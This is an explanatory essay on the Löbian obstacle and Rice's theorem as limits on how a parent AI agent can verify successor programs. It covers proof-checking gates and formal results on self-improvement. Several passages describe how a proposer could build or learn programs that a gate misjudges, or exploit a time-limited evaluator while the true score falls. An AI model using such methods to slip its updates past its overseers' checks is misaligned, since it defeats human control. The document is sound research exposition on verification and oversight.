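# The Löbian obstacle and the undecidability of checking successor programs

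## What does a parent have to know before it approves a successor?

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent that acts only on formal proofs considers building a second agent that also acts on proofs in the same formal system. The first agent cannot show in general that whatever the second one proves will be true, so it lacks a proof that the second one is safe to build. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) described the problem, which takes its name from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a different limit. It generalises the halting problem and implies that no checking procedure can correctly judge what every possible program does. Both theorems limit the assurance an agent can get about a program before running it.

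The parent is the agent that decides, and the successor is the new program. The successor may be a separate program or the parent's own next version, and for most purposes the difference is small. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) models an action as determining both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's next internal state. Rewriting its own code and leaving it unchanged are therefore both ordinary actions.

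Testing a successor may not give a parent enough assurance to approve it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that where mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing is not enough without a formal understanding of why the system should behave well outside the tests.

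In his announcement of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also argues that small risks add up over repeated rewrites. If testing reduces the chance of disaster to one in a hundred for each rewrite, and these chances are independent, an agent that rewrites itself a hundred times has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, each further rewrite adds no new chance of failure.

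### Two registers

Suppose a machine has two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number, and both start at 0. If the final numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the payoff is 20. If both registers still hold 0, the payoff is 0. For any other contents, the payoff is −1000.

Only 2 and 6, in either order, meet the condition, because the two numbers must be the solutions of x² − 8x + 12 = 0. The pair 3 and 5 has the right sum but the wrong product, and the pair 3 and 4 has the right product but the wrong sum, so each loses 1000. One such loss cancels the winnings from fifty successes, so a parent should leave the registers unchanged until it is sure.

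Now suppose that the parent considers starting a successor to solve the puzzle instead of solving it itself. The example is artificial, since any parent that can solve a quadratic equation needs no help, but in the cases that matter the successor is the better problem-solver. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, presented a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the consequence as the Vingean principle. A self-improving agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, since an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. With the registers, the parent therefore has to argue about whatever pair the successor may write, without first working out which pair that will be.

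Formal proof is a crude model of such abstract reasoning. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but says it chose this model because nothing better was available at the time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches more recent results for agents that maximise expected utility, weighing outcomes by their probability. Yudkowsky compares the situation with chess. A description of perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess computer, but someone who cannot give even that description has not understood the game. One reader objected under his post that there are so many unrelated ways to model a future AI that work on any single one has a tiny chance of ever being relevant. The objection has some force as a point about how to spend research effort, but it does not affect the logic of the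 register example.

The successor uses what Fallenstein and Soares call the suggester-verifier architecture. A suggester, which may be very clever but which the parent does not fully trust, proposes a pair of numbers with a formal proof that writing this pair yields a payoff of at least 0. A verifier checks the proof, and if it is valid, the successor writes the pair. If the suggester gives up or sends a faulty proof, the successor falls back to leaving the registers untouched. This fallback protects against disaster, but any gain has to come from the suggester.

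### What the code does

Before it starts this successor, the parent needs to know that the program works as described, and in particular that no number can reach a register unless a valid proof has first passed the verifier. A forgotten debugging command that writes 5 into the first register at start-up would cause a loss of 1000, however good the verifier is.

A program is a finite text that a computer executes step by step. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this notion to AI agents in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. A stored model together with the code that runs it is a finite string of bits, as is a software package, and any such string can be read as a single natural number. A program can run forever even though its text is finite. For example, "write 2, write 6, stop" finishes at once, but "add 1 to a counter and repeat" never does.

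A semantic property is a property of what a program does, regardless of its text. For example, one program might write 2 and 6 directly, while another solves the quadratic equation and writes the answers. Their texts differ greatly, but both have the semantic property of leaving 2 and 6 in the registers. "Contains the digit 6" is a property of the text alone, and a simple search can check it. But searching the text is a poor guide to behaviour, because a program may contain a disastrous command on a branch it never reaches.

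A question is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer, whatever the input. Whether a whole number is even is decidable, because the last digit gives the answer. Whether a program halts within a thousand steps is also decidable, because we can run it for a thousand steps and see. Moser and colleagues use the term gate for a procedure that approves or rejects a proposed successor, and they require a gate to halt with a verdict every time. A gate that might run forever would be useless to a parent that has to act.

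Without the time limit, a program can still list every program that eventually halts. In round n, it runs each of the first n programs for n steps and lists those that have stopped. Every halting program appears in some round. A program that runs forever never appears, but its absence after any given round doesn't show that it runs forever, because a program that halts later would also be absent. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members one by one like this, even if that program cannot confirm that something is not a member.

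For the register successor, the question about the code may well be easy to answer. The programmer can let only one command write to the registers, put the verifier directly before that command, and isolate the suggester from everything else. The parent then has to read only one short stretch of code and can ignore how the suggester works, however large it is.

### Whether the proofs are true

Suppose the parent has read the code and found no gap. It now knows that every pair the successor writes comes with a valid proof that writing it yields at least 0. But whether writing the pair actually yields at least 0 depends on the system in which the suggester constructs its proofs.

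A theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. In Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, S means "the next number after", so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). T is the theory in which an agent proves things, and it is always at least as strong as Peano arithmetic.

A proof in T is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

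1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from line 1, after replacing S0 + 0 by S0 as line 2 permits.

A machine can check the list without any representation of what the symbols mean. It compares the first two lines with the axioms and carries out the replacement in the third. It always finishes, because the list has a last line.

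Finding a proof is harder than checking one. The simplest method goes through all possible texts in order of length and checks each one. If the sentence has a proof, the method eventually finds it. If it has none, the search may go on for ever, and even after a million failures the searcher cannot tell whether the proof is a little longer or does not exist. The provable sentences of T therefore form a computably enumerable set, like the halting programs. The suggester-verifier design handles this by separating the search from the checking. The suggester does the open-ended search, and the parent can give it a deadline. If the search fails, the successor leaves the registers alone, so the only loss is the missed payoff of 20.

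For any sentence φ, the notation □φ abbreviates "there is a proof of φ in T". Proofs are finite texts, which can be encoded as numbers, so □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic, and T can prove things about it. But φ and □φ have different subjects. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, while "□(1 + 1 = 2)" is about the existence of a proof in T.

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Adding the axiom 1 × 7 = 12 to Peano arithmetic makes it inconsistent, since the enlarged theory proves 7 = 12. The ordinary rules of logic derive every sentence from a contradiction, including "writing 1 and 7 pays 20". A verifier for this theory could therefore work without error and still approve any pair.

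A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, which is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, a theory of the register machine might have a misprint in its axioms that sets the penalty for wrong contents to 0 instead of 1000. The misprint causes no contradiction, but the suggester can now prove in this theory that writing 3 and 4 scores at least 0. The verifier correctly finds the proof valid, and the successor incurs the penalty of 1000.

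Logicians express the soundness of T in T's own language with the soundness schema, which consists of the statements □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ") for every sentence φ. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a single instance, the one where φ is 0 = 1, already amounts to consistency. Since 0 = 1 is false, that instance can hold only if 0 = 1 is not provable in T.

### The parent's argument

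Write Safe(a) for "action a pays at least 0". The parent, which also reasons in T, would like to argue as follows:

1. For every action a that the successor takes, either □Safe(a) or a leaves the registers untouched.
2. For every action a, □Safe(a) → Safe(a).
3. Therefore Safe(a) holds for every action a that the successor takes.

The parent gets line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is part of the soundness schema, and the parent cannot get it from the code. Line 3 follows because untouched registers have a payoff of 0.

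Fallenstein and Soares give a more general form of this argument, for any finite set of actions and observations. They add the assumptions that the parent's action really installs the successor and that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's. Their formula also has a term for the chance that the environment interferes and the successor no longer simply takes in an observation and acts on it. In the register example, this term covers a power cut after the successor has written 2 and before it has written 6. The registers are then left with 2 and 0, a loss of 1000, even though the code and the proof were both correct.

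A human designer looking at the successor from outside will readily accept line 2, because anyone who believes the axioms of T also believes what follows from them. The parent, however, has to prove line 2 in T.

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no procedure that always halts can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. A parent therefore cannot have a general method for obtaining statements like line 1, though it may well obtain such a statement for a particular successor, such as the program with a single guarded write command.

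By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T already proves φ. T therefore supports the step from "the successor has a proof that this pair is safe" to "this pair is safe" only for pairs that T can already prove safe, but the parent wanted to take that step for pairs it had never examined.

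## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out?

For the register successor, the parent could prove line 1 of its argument by reading one short stretch of code. A method that did the same for every possible program would give the parent a gate that is both reliable, meaning it never approves a bad successor, and complete, meaning it never rejects a good one. No such gate exists, and the proof starts from the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

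### The halting problem

Suppose someone offers a checker that reads the text of any program and, after finitely many steps, correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever". In a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program", Strachey (1965) defeated every such checker with a routine of a few lines. The routine, P, works as follows:

1. Run the checker on P.
2. If the answer is "halts", go back to step 1.
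3. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

If the checker answers "halts", P loops forever. If it answers "runs forever", P stops. Either answer is wrong, so no checker can be right about every program. The argument assumes nothing about how the checker works except that it always gives an answer.

P has to run the checker on its own text, which raises the question of how a text can contain itself. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a version that avoids this difficulty. Its program q takes the text of a program p as input and uses the checker to find out whether p would halt when given its own text. If so, q loops forever, and if not, q halts. Since q is itself a text, we can feed it to q, just as a programmer can open a text editor's source code in that same editor. Then q halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction.

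For programs without input, such as P, the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now the recursion theorem. Take any mechanical procedure that turns one program text into another. The theorem guarantees that some program behaves exactly like the text that the procedure makes out of it. Now let the procedure insert a text into the gap in the template "run the checker on ___ and do the opposite of its answer". Some program e must then behave exactly like the template with e in the gap, and this e does the job of P. (The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability in much the same way.)

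Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never mentions halting and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no procedure can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

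If a program halts, running it long enough will confirm this, but no general method can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. The set of halting programs is computably enumerable, meaning that a program can list its members, but the set of programs that run forever is not. If it were, we could run both lists side by side until a given program appeared on one of them, which would solve the halting problem.

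### Rice's theorem

For a parent, what a successor does to the registers matters more than whether it halts. Rice's theorem covers questions about what a program does, too. Its proof shows that if a gate could decide a semantic property that only some programs have, it could be used to solve the halting problem.

Take the property "leaves a pair in the registers that pays 20", and suppose that some gate always decides it correctly. Someone now hands us an arbitrary program a and wants to know whether it halts. We write a new program t:

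1. Run a in an isolated part of the memory, where it cannot touch the registers.
2. Write 2 and 6 into the registers and stop.

If a halts, t reaches step 2 and earns 20. If a runs forever, t never reaches step 2, the registers stay at 0 and the payoff is 0. So t has the property exactly if a halts, and we can use the gate's verdict on t to decide whether a halts. We never run t, but only write its text and pass it to the gate, which always halts by assumption. This would give us a correct halting checker, and we have seen that there is none, so there is no such gate either.

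Line 1 of the parent's argument concerns a different property, that the payoff is at least 0. A program that runs forever without touching the registers has this property, so step 2 needs a program that lacks it, such as "write 5 into the first register and stop". With this change, t's payoff is at least 0 exactly if a never halts, and the gate would again solve the halting problem.

The same construction works for any semantic property that some programs have and others lack. If an idle loop, which runs forever and does nothing else, has the property, choose a program b that lacks it. Otherwise, choose a program b that has it. Let t run a and then behave like b. If a halts, t behaves like b, and if a runs forever, t behaves like the idle loop. Because a semantic property depends only on behaviour, the gate's verdict on t again reveals whether a halts. The argument fails for a property of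 the text, such as "contains the digit 6", because t can behave exactly like b without sharing b's text.

Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) studies the sets of numbers that programs generate, and derives the theorem as a corollary of a more detailed result. Rice took the theorem to show that no general method can extract any information about such a set from a program that generates it, but he immediately added that special methods will exist for particular functions. People who cite the theorem to argue against checking software often leave out this qualification.

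Undecidable properties also differ in what observing a program can reveal. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper with three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. Watching a program for long enough will expose any breach of the first rule, but no procedure can confirm that every compliant program complies. For the other two rules, no procedure can confirm every breach either. For example, if a program's report has stopped under one secret but not under another, the shorter version may be finished or merely slow. "Never write a losing pair" is a prohibition like the first rule, so running a bad successor will eventually expose it, but only after the parent has lost 1000.

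### A successor that is good if rejected

Moser and colleagues apply these ideas to an agent that considers replacing itself. They score a program 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A successor is an improvement if it scores higher than its parent. The gate receives the texts of both programs and must always reach a verdict. Their Theorem 1 states that no such gate is both reliable and complete.

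For the proof, take a parent that halts and outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The recursion theorem allows us to write the following successor, q, which I will call the contrary program:

1. Run the gate on the parent and q.
2. If the gate approves q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate approves q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than the parent. The gate is therefore not reliable.

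Now suppose the gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than the parent. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

Only step 1 of the proof relies on the gate halting. If the gate ran forever on q, q would also run forever and score 0, but the gate would not have made a false judgement because it would have made none.

The same construction works with the registers. Suppose the parent leaves them untouched, for a payoff of 0. The contrary successor writes 5 into the first register if the gate approves it, and 2 and 6 if the gate rejects it. The results for four simple gates are as follows.

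| Gate | Verdict | What the successor writes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every program | Approve | 5 | −1000 |
| Rejects every program | Reject | 2 and 6 | 20 |
| Rejects any text with the command "write 5" | Reject | 2 and 6 | 20 |
| Runs the program for 1000 steps and approves it unless a losing pair appears | Approve | 5 | −1000 |

The third gate finds the command "write 5" in the text and rejects the successor, and because of that rejection the successor never executes the command. The fourth gate detects nothing suspicious because the successor spends its first 1000 steps running a copy of the gate.

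Moser and colleagues use a simple score for convenience, but their proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. Average reward and the success rate on a benchmark both qualify. They also formalised their three theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An error in the logic is therefore unlikely, and a sceptic would do better to question whether the model fits real systems.

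They concede that, for a gate that judges single candidates, Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, because "scores higher than the parent" is a semantic property like any other once the parent is fixed. Their proof adds an explicit program on which the gate fails, which they regard as the formal counterpart of a system that learns to exploit its evaluator. The comparison fits only the half of the construction in which the program is bad and the gate approves it. In the other half, the program is good only if the gate rejects it, and nobody has a motive to build such an update. The proof needs this half because a gate could otherwise avoid failure by rejecting everything suspicious.

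### For every gate, some program

The theorem states that every gate misjudges some program. Which program depends on the gate, and there is no program that every gate misjudges. Any successor is either good, in which case the gate that approves everything is right about it, or bad, in which case the gate that rejects everything is right about it.

A different gate can easily judge even the contrary program. Suppose q is the contrary program for gate A. Gate B runs A on q and reverses the verdict, which gives the correct answer, and it copies A on all other programs. But B also always halts, so the theorem gives a contrary program for B. The same is true of a gate C that handles both contrary programs, and of every gate built by a further repair.

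A contrary program contains a copy of its gate, or instructions for reconstructing it, so it is about as long as the gate. Pérez-Acle makes this precise by proving that any n-bit set of checkable rules that never approves a forbidden program fails to approve some permitted program of about n bits. A longer set of rules may cover more programs, but it will still miss some permitted program of about its own length.

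Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs that refer to themselves, and concluded that the obstruction arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Undecidability is therefore unlikely to cause much trouble with programs that nobody has designed to cause it. But successors are not random programs, and a suggester that has learned how a gate behaves might look for candidates that the gate misjudges. The simulations don't measure how often it would find one.

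### Search, coin tosses and secrecy

It may be too much to expect a gate to judge every candidate correctly, but a parent needs only one good successor to improve. It might therefore use a searcher, a program that looks through a list of proposals and returns one that is an improvement. In Theorem 2, Moser and colleagues set generous conditions for the searcher. It can read the code of the program that makes the proposals, and it doesn't have to return anything if the list contains no improvement. Anything it does return must be an improvement from the list.

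The proof uses a list of proposals in which the first is a program q and the rest are copies of the parent, which scores 0. When q runs, it first runs the searcher on this same list. It outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0, so the searcher has returned a program that is no improvement. If the searcher does not pick q, then q scores 1, so the list contains an improvement and the searcher has to return something. But it can only return a copy of the parent, which is not an improvement. Having many proposals to choose from doesn't help if all but one are useless, because finding an improvement then amounts to judging the remaining one.

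A gate might also toss coins, so that no program can predict its verdict. Proposition 1 covers such gates if they always halt and give the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. A program without coins can simulate every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the gate's probability of approval. If it approved whenever this probability was at least one half, it would be a reliable and complete gate that doesn't use chance, which Theorem 1 rules out. The contrary program can also make this calculation and do the opposite of the likelier verdict.

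The calculation always ends, even if the number of tosses varies. The possible sequences form a tree that forks at every toss. If the tree were infinite, at least one of the two branches at the first fork would be infinite, then at least one of the two at the next fork, and so on. Following the infinite branches would give a sequence of tosses on which the gate never halts, contrary to the assumption.

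A proposer that does not have the gate's code cannot use it to construct the contrary program, and Moser and colleagues accept that secrecy is a defence against that particular proposer. But the program on which the gate fails still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate from the verdicts it sees. Letting the gate remember earlier cases does not help, since the theorem applies to it in each state its memory can be in. Dividing the work among several agents, such as a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator, does not help either, because a single program can simulate them all. The construction does fail if the candidates cannot depend on the gate in any way, but then the proposer must receive no feedback, which would be a severe restriction for a system that is meant to improve.

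The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human, because Moser and colleagues define gates as computable procedures. They draw the lesson that designers can base decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the proof does not show that human reviewers can correctly judge the programs that machines misjudge.

### What remains possible

A parent usually has to judge one particular successor rather than all programs, and no theorem prevents it from reaching a correct and justified verdict on that one. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) compares this to mathematics, where no procedure decides, for every sentence, whether a theory proves it, but mathematicians still prove particular theorems.

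A finite proof can even establish that something will never happen. For example, the program "add 1 to a counter and repeat" runs forever. Both registers hold 0 at the start and no step changes them, so by induction they hold 0 after any number of steps. This proves, without running the program, that it never loses anything.

For other programs, nobody currently knows whether they are safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. It did not perform the operation in tests of up to a million steps. Neither Turing's argument nor Rice's rules out a proof that it is safe.

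A parent can also restrict which programs it will consider. It might accept only programs with the same guarded write command as the register successor. The parent can recognise this form by simply inspecting the text, and a single proof covers every program that has it. Admitting only programs that halt on every input is not enough, because Rice showed that his result still holds under that restriction. For any program a, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs a for n steps, and outputs 1 if a has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but to know whether it ever outputs 1 we would have to know whether a halts.

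Finally, a gate can have a third answer, "unsure". Whatever the contrary program does when it receives that answer, the gate has not made a false judgement. A gate that always answers "unsure" is useless, however, so the value of such a gate depends on how often it reaches a verdict. A gate with two answers can also be reliable without being complete if rejection means only "not shown to be good". The proof-checking gate works like this, so it rejects some good successors.

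Pérez-Acle turns this into a more useful goal for a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must admit some programs and refuse others, and either verdict is acceptable for the rest. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Suppose the parent must admit all successors with the single guarded write command and refuse all that can lose money. Admitting exactly those with the guarded command is enough, provided the verifier accepts only proofs of true statements. The parent does not need to identify the many harmless programs of other kinds.

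### Time limits

The impossibility proofs allow programs to run for any length of time. In their Theorem 3, Moser and colleagues replace the score with a bounded score, which is 1 if the program halts within a fixed number of steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for producing each one.

Suppose the searcher allows 1000 steps for each evaluation and considers ten proposals, with up to 500 steps to produce each. It first runs the parent for up to 1000 steps and records its bounded score. It then generates and runs the proposals in turn, skipping any that do not arrive in time, and returns the first one that scores higher than the parent. The procedure simulates at most 1000 + 10 × 1500 = 16,000 steps, so it always halts. Any program it returns has a higher bounded score than the parent, and the searcher will return one if all ten proposals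 arrive in time and at least one is an improvement. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance.

The contrary program fails here because it runs out of time. To find out whether the searcher will pick it, it has to run the searcher, which in turn runs the contrary program for up to 1000 steps. To finish within that limit and still have time to produce its output, the contrary program would have to simulate its own full run in fewer steps than that run takes. This is impossible because simulating a program takes at least as many steps as running it. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the searcher is right not to pick it.

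If the contrary program runs past step 1000, it eventually detects that the searcher has passed it over and outputs 1. By the original score, the searcher has then missed an improvement, as in Theorem 2. The original question is no easier than before, but the time limit replaces it with a question about the first 1000 steps, which the searcher can answer by running them.

How long the answer takes depends on the step limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct about what programs do within the limit must, for some program, run for essentially that many steps itself. If it were faster, a program could run the checker on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. This hardly matters for a limit of 1000 steps, but if a successor is supposed to work for years, some candidates would take years to check.

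A time limit can also make a gate approve a program that later breaks a prohibition. For example, a gate that checks only the first 1000 steps approves a program that counts to 1001 and then writes a forbidden 5 into the first register. This check is enough if the parent switches the successor off after 1000 steps, but not if the parent wants the successor to keep working.

Even without such a trap, a series of updates can raise the bounded score every time while lowering the true score, as Moser and colleagues describe in Proposition 2. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and a limit of 1000 steps for each. It originally solves all ten, but too slowly to meet the limit on any of them. Each update makes it solve one task within the limit but get another wrong.

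| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is correct about the bounded score approves all five updates, yet the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. The gate misses the loss because the lost answers would have arrived after the limit. This happens even though no program in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive anyone.

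Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit short for each update and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In this series, a longer limit would include the slow answers again and reveal the decline. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted its updates to the schedule of longer evaluations.

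## How does demanding a proof get round undecidability, and what does it cost?

A gate that judges successors by their text alone will misjudge some of them. A proof-checking gate avoids false approvals by requiring whoever proposes a successor to supply a formal proof that it is good. The gate only checks the proof, and it rejects any successor whose proof is missing or faulty, even if that successor is good.

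The register successor already has a small gate of this kind, because its verifier requires a proof for every pair the suggester proposes. The parent can apply the same rule to whole programs.

### How the gate works

Suppose the parent requires that a successor never write a losing pair. The text of a program q is a number, so "q never writes a losing pair" is a statement of arithmetic, and T can express it. Call this statement Harmless(q). When someone submits q together with a text d, which is supposed to be the proof, the gate does the following:

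1. Read q and write down the sentence Harmless(q).
2. Check that every line of d is an axiom of T or follows from earlier lines by a rule.
3. Check that the last line of d is the sentence from step 1.
4. Approve q if both checks succeed. Otherwise, reject it.

The gate itself has to write the sentence to be proved. Otherwise a proposer could submit a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 + 1 = 2 or a claim about another program.

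This procedure always halts, because d is a finite text. The gate never runs q, so it doesn't matter whether q runs forever. The proposer has to do the open-ended search for d, just as the suggester has to search for a proof about each pair.

The gate is reliable if T is sound, because it approves q only when T proves Harmless(q), and a sound theory proves only true sentences. For a prohibition like this one, consistency is enough, as long as T's axioms describe the machine and the payoffs correctly. Suppose T proved Harmless(q), but q wrote a losing pair at step 5000. Listing the 5000 steps would give a proof in T that q does this, so T would be inconsistent.

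### Why it must reject good successors

A program can list every successor that the gate could approve. The provable sentences of T are computably enumerable, so the program can go through them and add q to its list whenever it finds one of the form Harmless(q).

No program can list all the harmless successors. For any program a, let t be the program that runs a and then writes 5 into the first register. As we saw with Rice's theorem, t is harmless exactly if a runs forever. A program that listed all harmless programs would therefore let us list all programs that run forever, which no program can do.

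So the approvable programs and the harmless programs are different sets. If T is sound, every approvable program is harmless, and therefore some harmless programs have no proof that the gate would accept. There must be infinitely many of these. If there were only finitely many, adding them to the list by hand would complete it, which is impossible.

Moser and colleagues apply this argument to improvements. They score programs and call a pair an improvement if the parent scores 0 and the successor scores 1. Running the successor will confirm a score of 1. But a parent can also score 0 by running forever, and no program can list exactly the parents that do. The paper concludes that any gate with a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements, and it counts the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, as such a gate.

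In this form the argument depends on the parent varying. Suppose instead that the parent is one particular program that halts and outputs 0. A successor then improves on it exactly if it halts and outputs 1, and a written record of its run is a proof that it does. Every improvement on this parent therefore has a proof that the gate accepts. (This includes a contrary program that consults the gate without a proof, since the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, and the record of that run is a valid proof.)

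The gate cannot always confirm that something will never happen. If a successor only has to earn 20 and stop, the record of its run is proof enough, although that record may be as long as the run. If a successor has to stay harmless for as long as it runs, there may be no record that proves it will.

### A harmless program that T cannot approve

The argument about lists shows that the gate rejects harmless programs without identifying one. An example is the following program, c, which looks for a contradiction in T:

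1. Take the next text, in order of length.
2. Check whether it is a valid proof of 0 = 1 in T.
3. If it is, write 5 into the first register and stop. If not, go back to step 1.

*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) describes this kind of search by treating each whole number as the contents of a text file that may hold a proof. If T is consistent, c never finds a proof of 0 = 1, so it runs forever and the registers and payoff stay at 0. Anyone who trusts T should therefore regard c as harmless.

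T cannot prove Harmless(c). T can prove from c's code that c writes 5 if and only if there is a proof of 0 = 1, so a proof of Harmless(c) in T could be extended in a few lines to a proof that T is consistent. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. The same result follows from Löb's theorem with 0 = 1 for φ. The consistency of T amounts to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

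The gate therefore rejects c, whatever text comes with it. Running c does not settle whether it is harmless either. A stronger theory, T plus the axiom that T is consistent, can prove that c is harmless. But a gate that uses the stronger theory will reject a new version of c that looks for contradictions in that theory.

*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009, since updated) describes a self-referential variant, a machine that lists the theorems of T and stops if it finds one stating that the machine itself never stops. In the register world, such a program writes 5 if it finds a proof that it is harmless. If there were a proof, the program would find it and write 5, so T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, there is no proof, and the program searches forever without doing any harm.

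The search for contradictions also shows why consistency is not always enough. Suppose we add to T the axiom "T is inconsistent". If T is consistent, the axiom is false, but adding it causes no contradiction because T cannot refute it. The enlarged theory proves that a search for a contradiction in T will succeed. A gate that uses this theory and demands a payoff of 20 would therefore approve a program that searches for a contradiction in T and then writes 2 and 6. The program would search forever and earn nothing. According to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018), some have argued that even a standard theory of mathematics might be wrong in this way about whether a machine halts.

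The table shows how a gate that uses a sound theory T treats five successors, assuming that each arrives with the best proof available.

| Successor | Does it lose money? | Does T prove it harmless? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 2 and 6 | No | Yes | Approve |
| Adds 1 to a counter forever | No | Yes, by induction | Approve |
| Writes 5 | Yes | No | Reject |
| Searches for a contradiction in T and writes 5 if it finds one | No | No | Reject |
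| Searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and writes 5 if it finds one | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Reject until someone supplies a proof |

A rejection can therefore mean that the program is bad, that nobody has found a proof yet, or that no proof exists in T, and the gate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### The parent chooses what to build

A parent with work to do has no reason to build c. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff address Rice's theorem and the halting problem in two footnotes to their 2013 paper. Both results are about arbitrary programs, but an agent building its own successor can choose a program about which it can prove what it needs. It still has to pass over infinitely many good programs that it can't prove are good, but it loses little as long as it can find a proof for some program that does the job.

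The parent can also change a program to make it easier to prove harmless. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, point out that adding run-time checks simplifies the proof but slows the program. For example, the parent can put a guard in front of c's write command that works out what the registers would hold after the write and blocks the write if that pair would lose money. T can prove that the guarded program is harmless, because any write that gets past the guard is safe. This proof does not depend on whether T is consistent. If T is consistent, c never reaches the write command, so the guarded program does the same thing as c.

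The same trick works for every harmless program that writes both registers at once. The guard never blocks anything, so the guarded program behaves like the original, only more slowly, and it has a short proof. So for this requirement, the gate rules out some program texts but no harmless behaviour.

This works because the guard can apply a simple test, here one addition and one multiplication, before any damage occurs. If a successor must eventually answer every request, the guard has no particular action to block, because the failure is never answering. And if the successor is better than the parent at telling which actions are safe, the parent may not have a suitable test to put in the guard.

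### The same bargain in compilers

Programmers accept a similar tradeoff when they use a strict compiler, the program that translates their code for the machine. The Rust compiler rejects code that might misuse memory. For example, it allows either one reference that can change a piece of data or any number that can only read it, but not both at once. *RefCell&lt;T&gt; and the Interior Mutability Pattern*, a chapter of Brown University's Rust textbook, mentions the halting problem and explains that the compiler rejects some correct programs because it cannot be sure about them. Rejecting a correct program only inconveniences the programmer, but if the compiler accepted a wrong one, users could no longer trust its guarantees.

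The chapter then shows a way round the compiler's check that works much like the guard. A programmer who is sure that some code follows the rules can wrap the data in a type called RefCell, which moves the check to run time. If the code breaks the rules, the program stops with an error. Using RefCell makes the program slightly slower, and a mistake may not be found until after release.

*The Usability of Ownership* (Crichton, 2020) describes another drawback. When the compiler rejects code, the code may be dangerous, or the analysis may only be too weak to approve it. A programmer has to know which it is to fix the problem, and Crichton asks how ordinary users are supposed to work that out.

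### Code that comes with a proof

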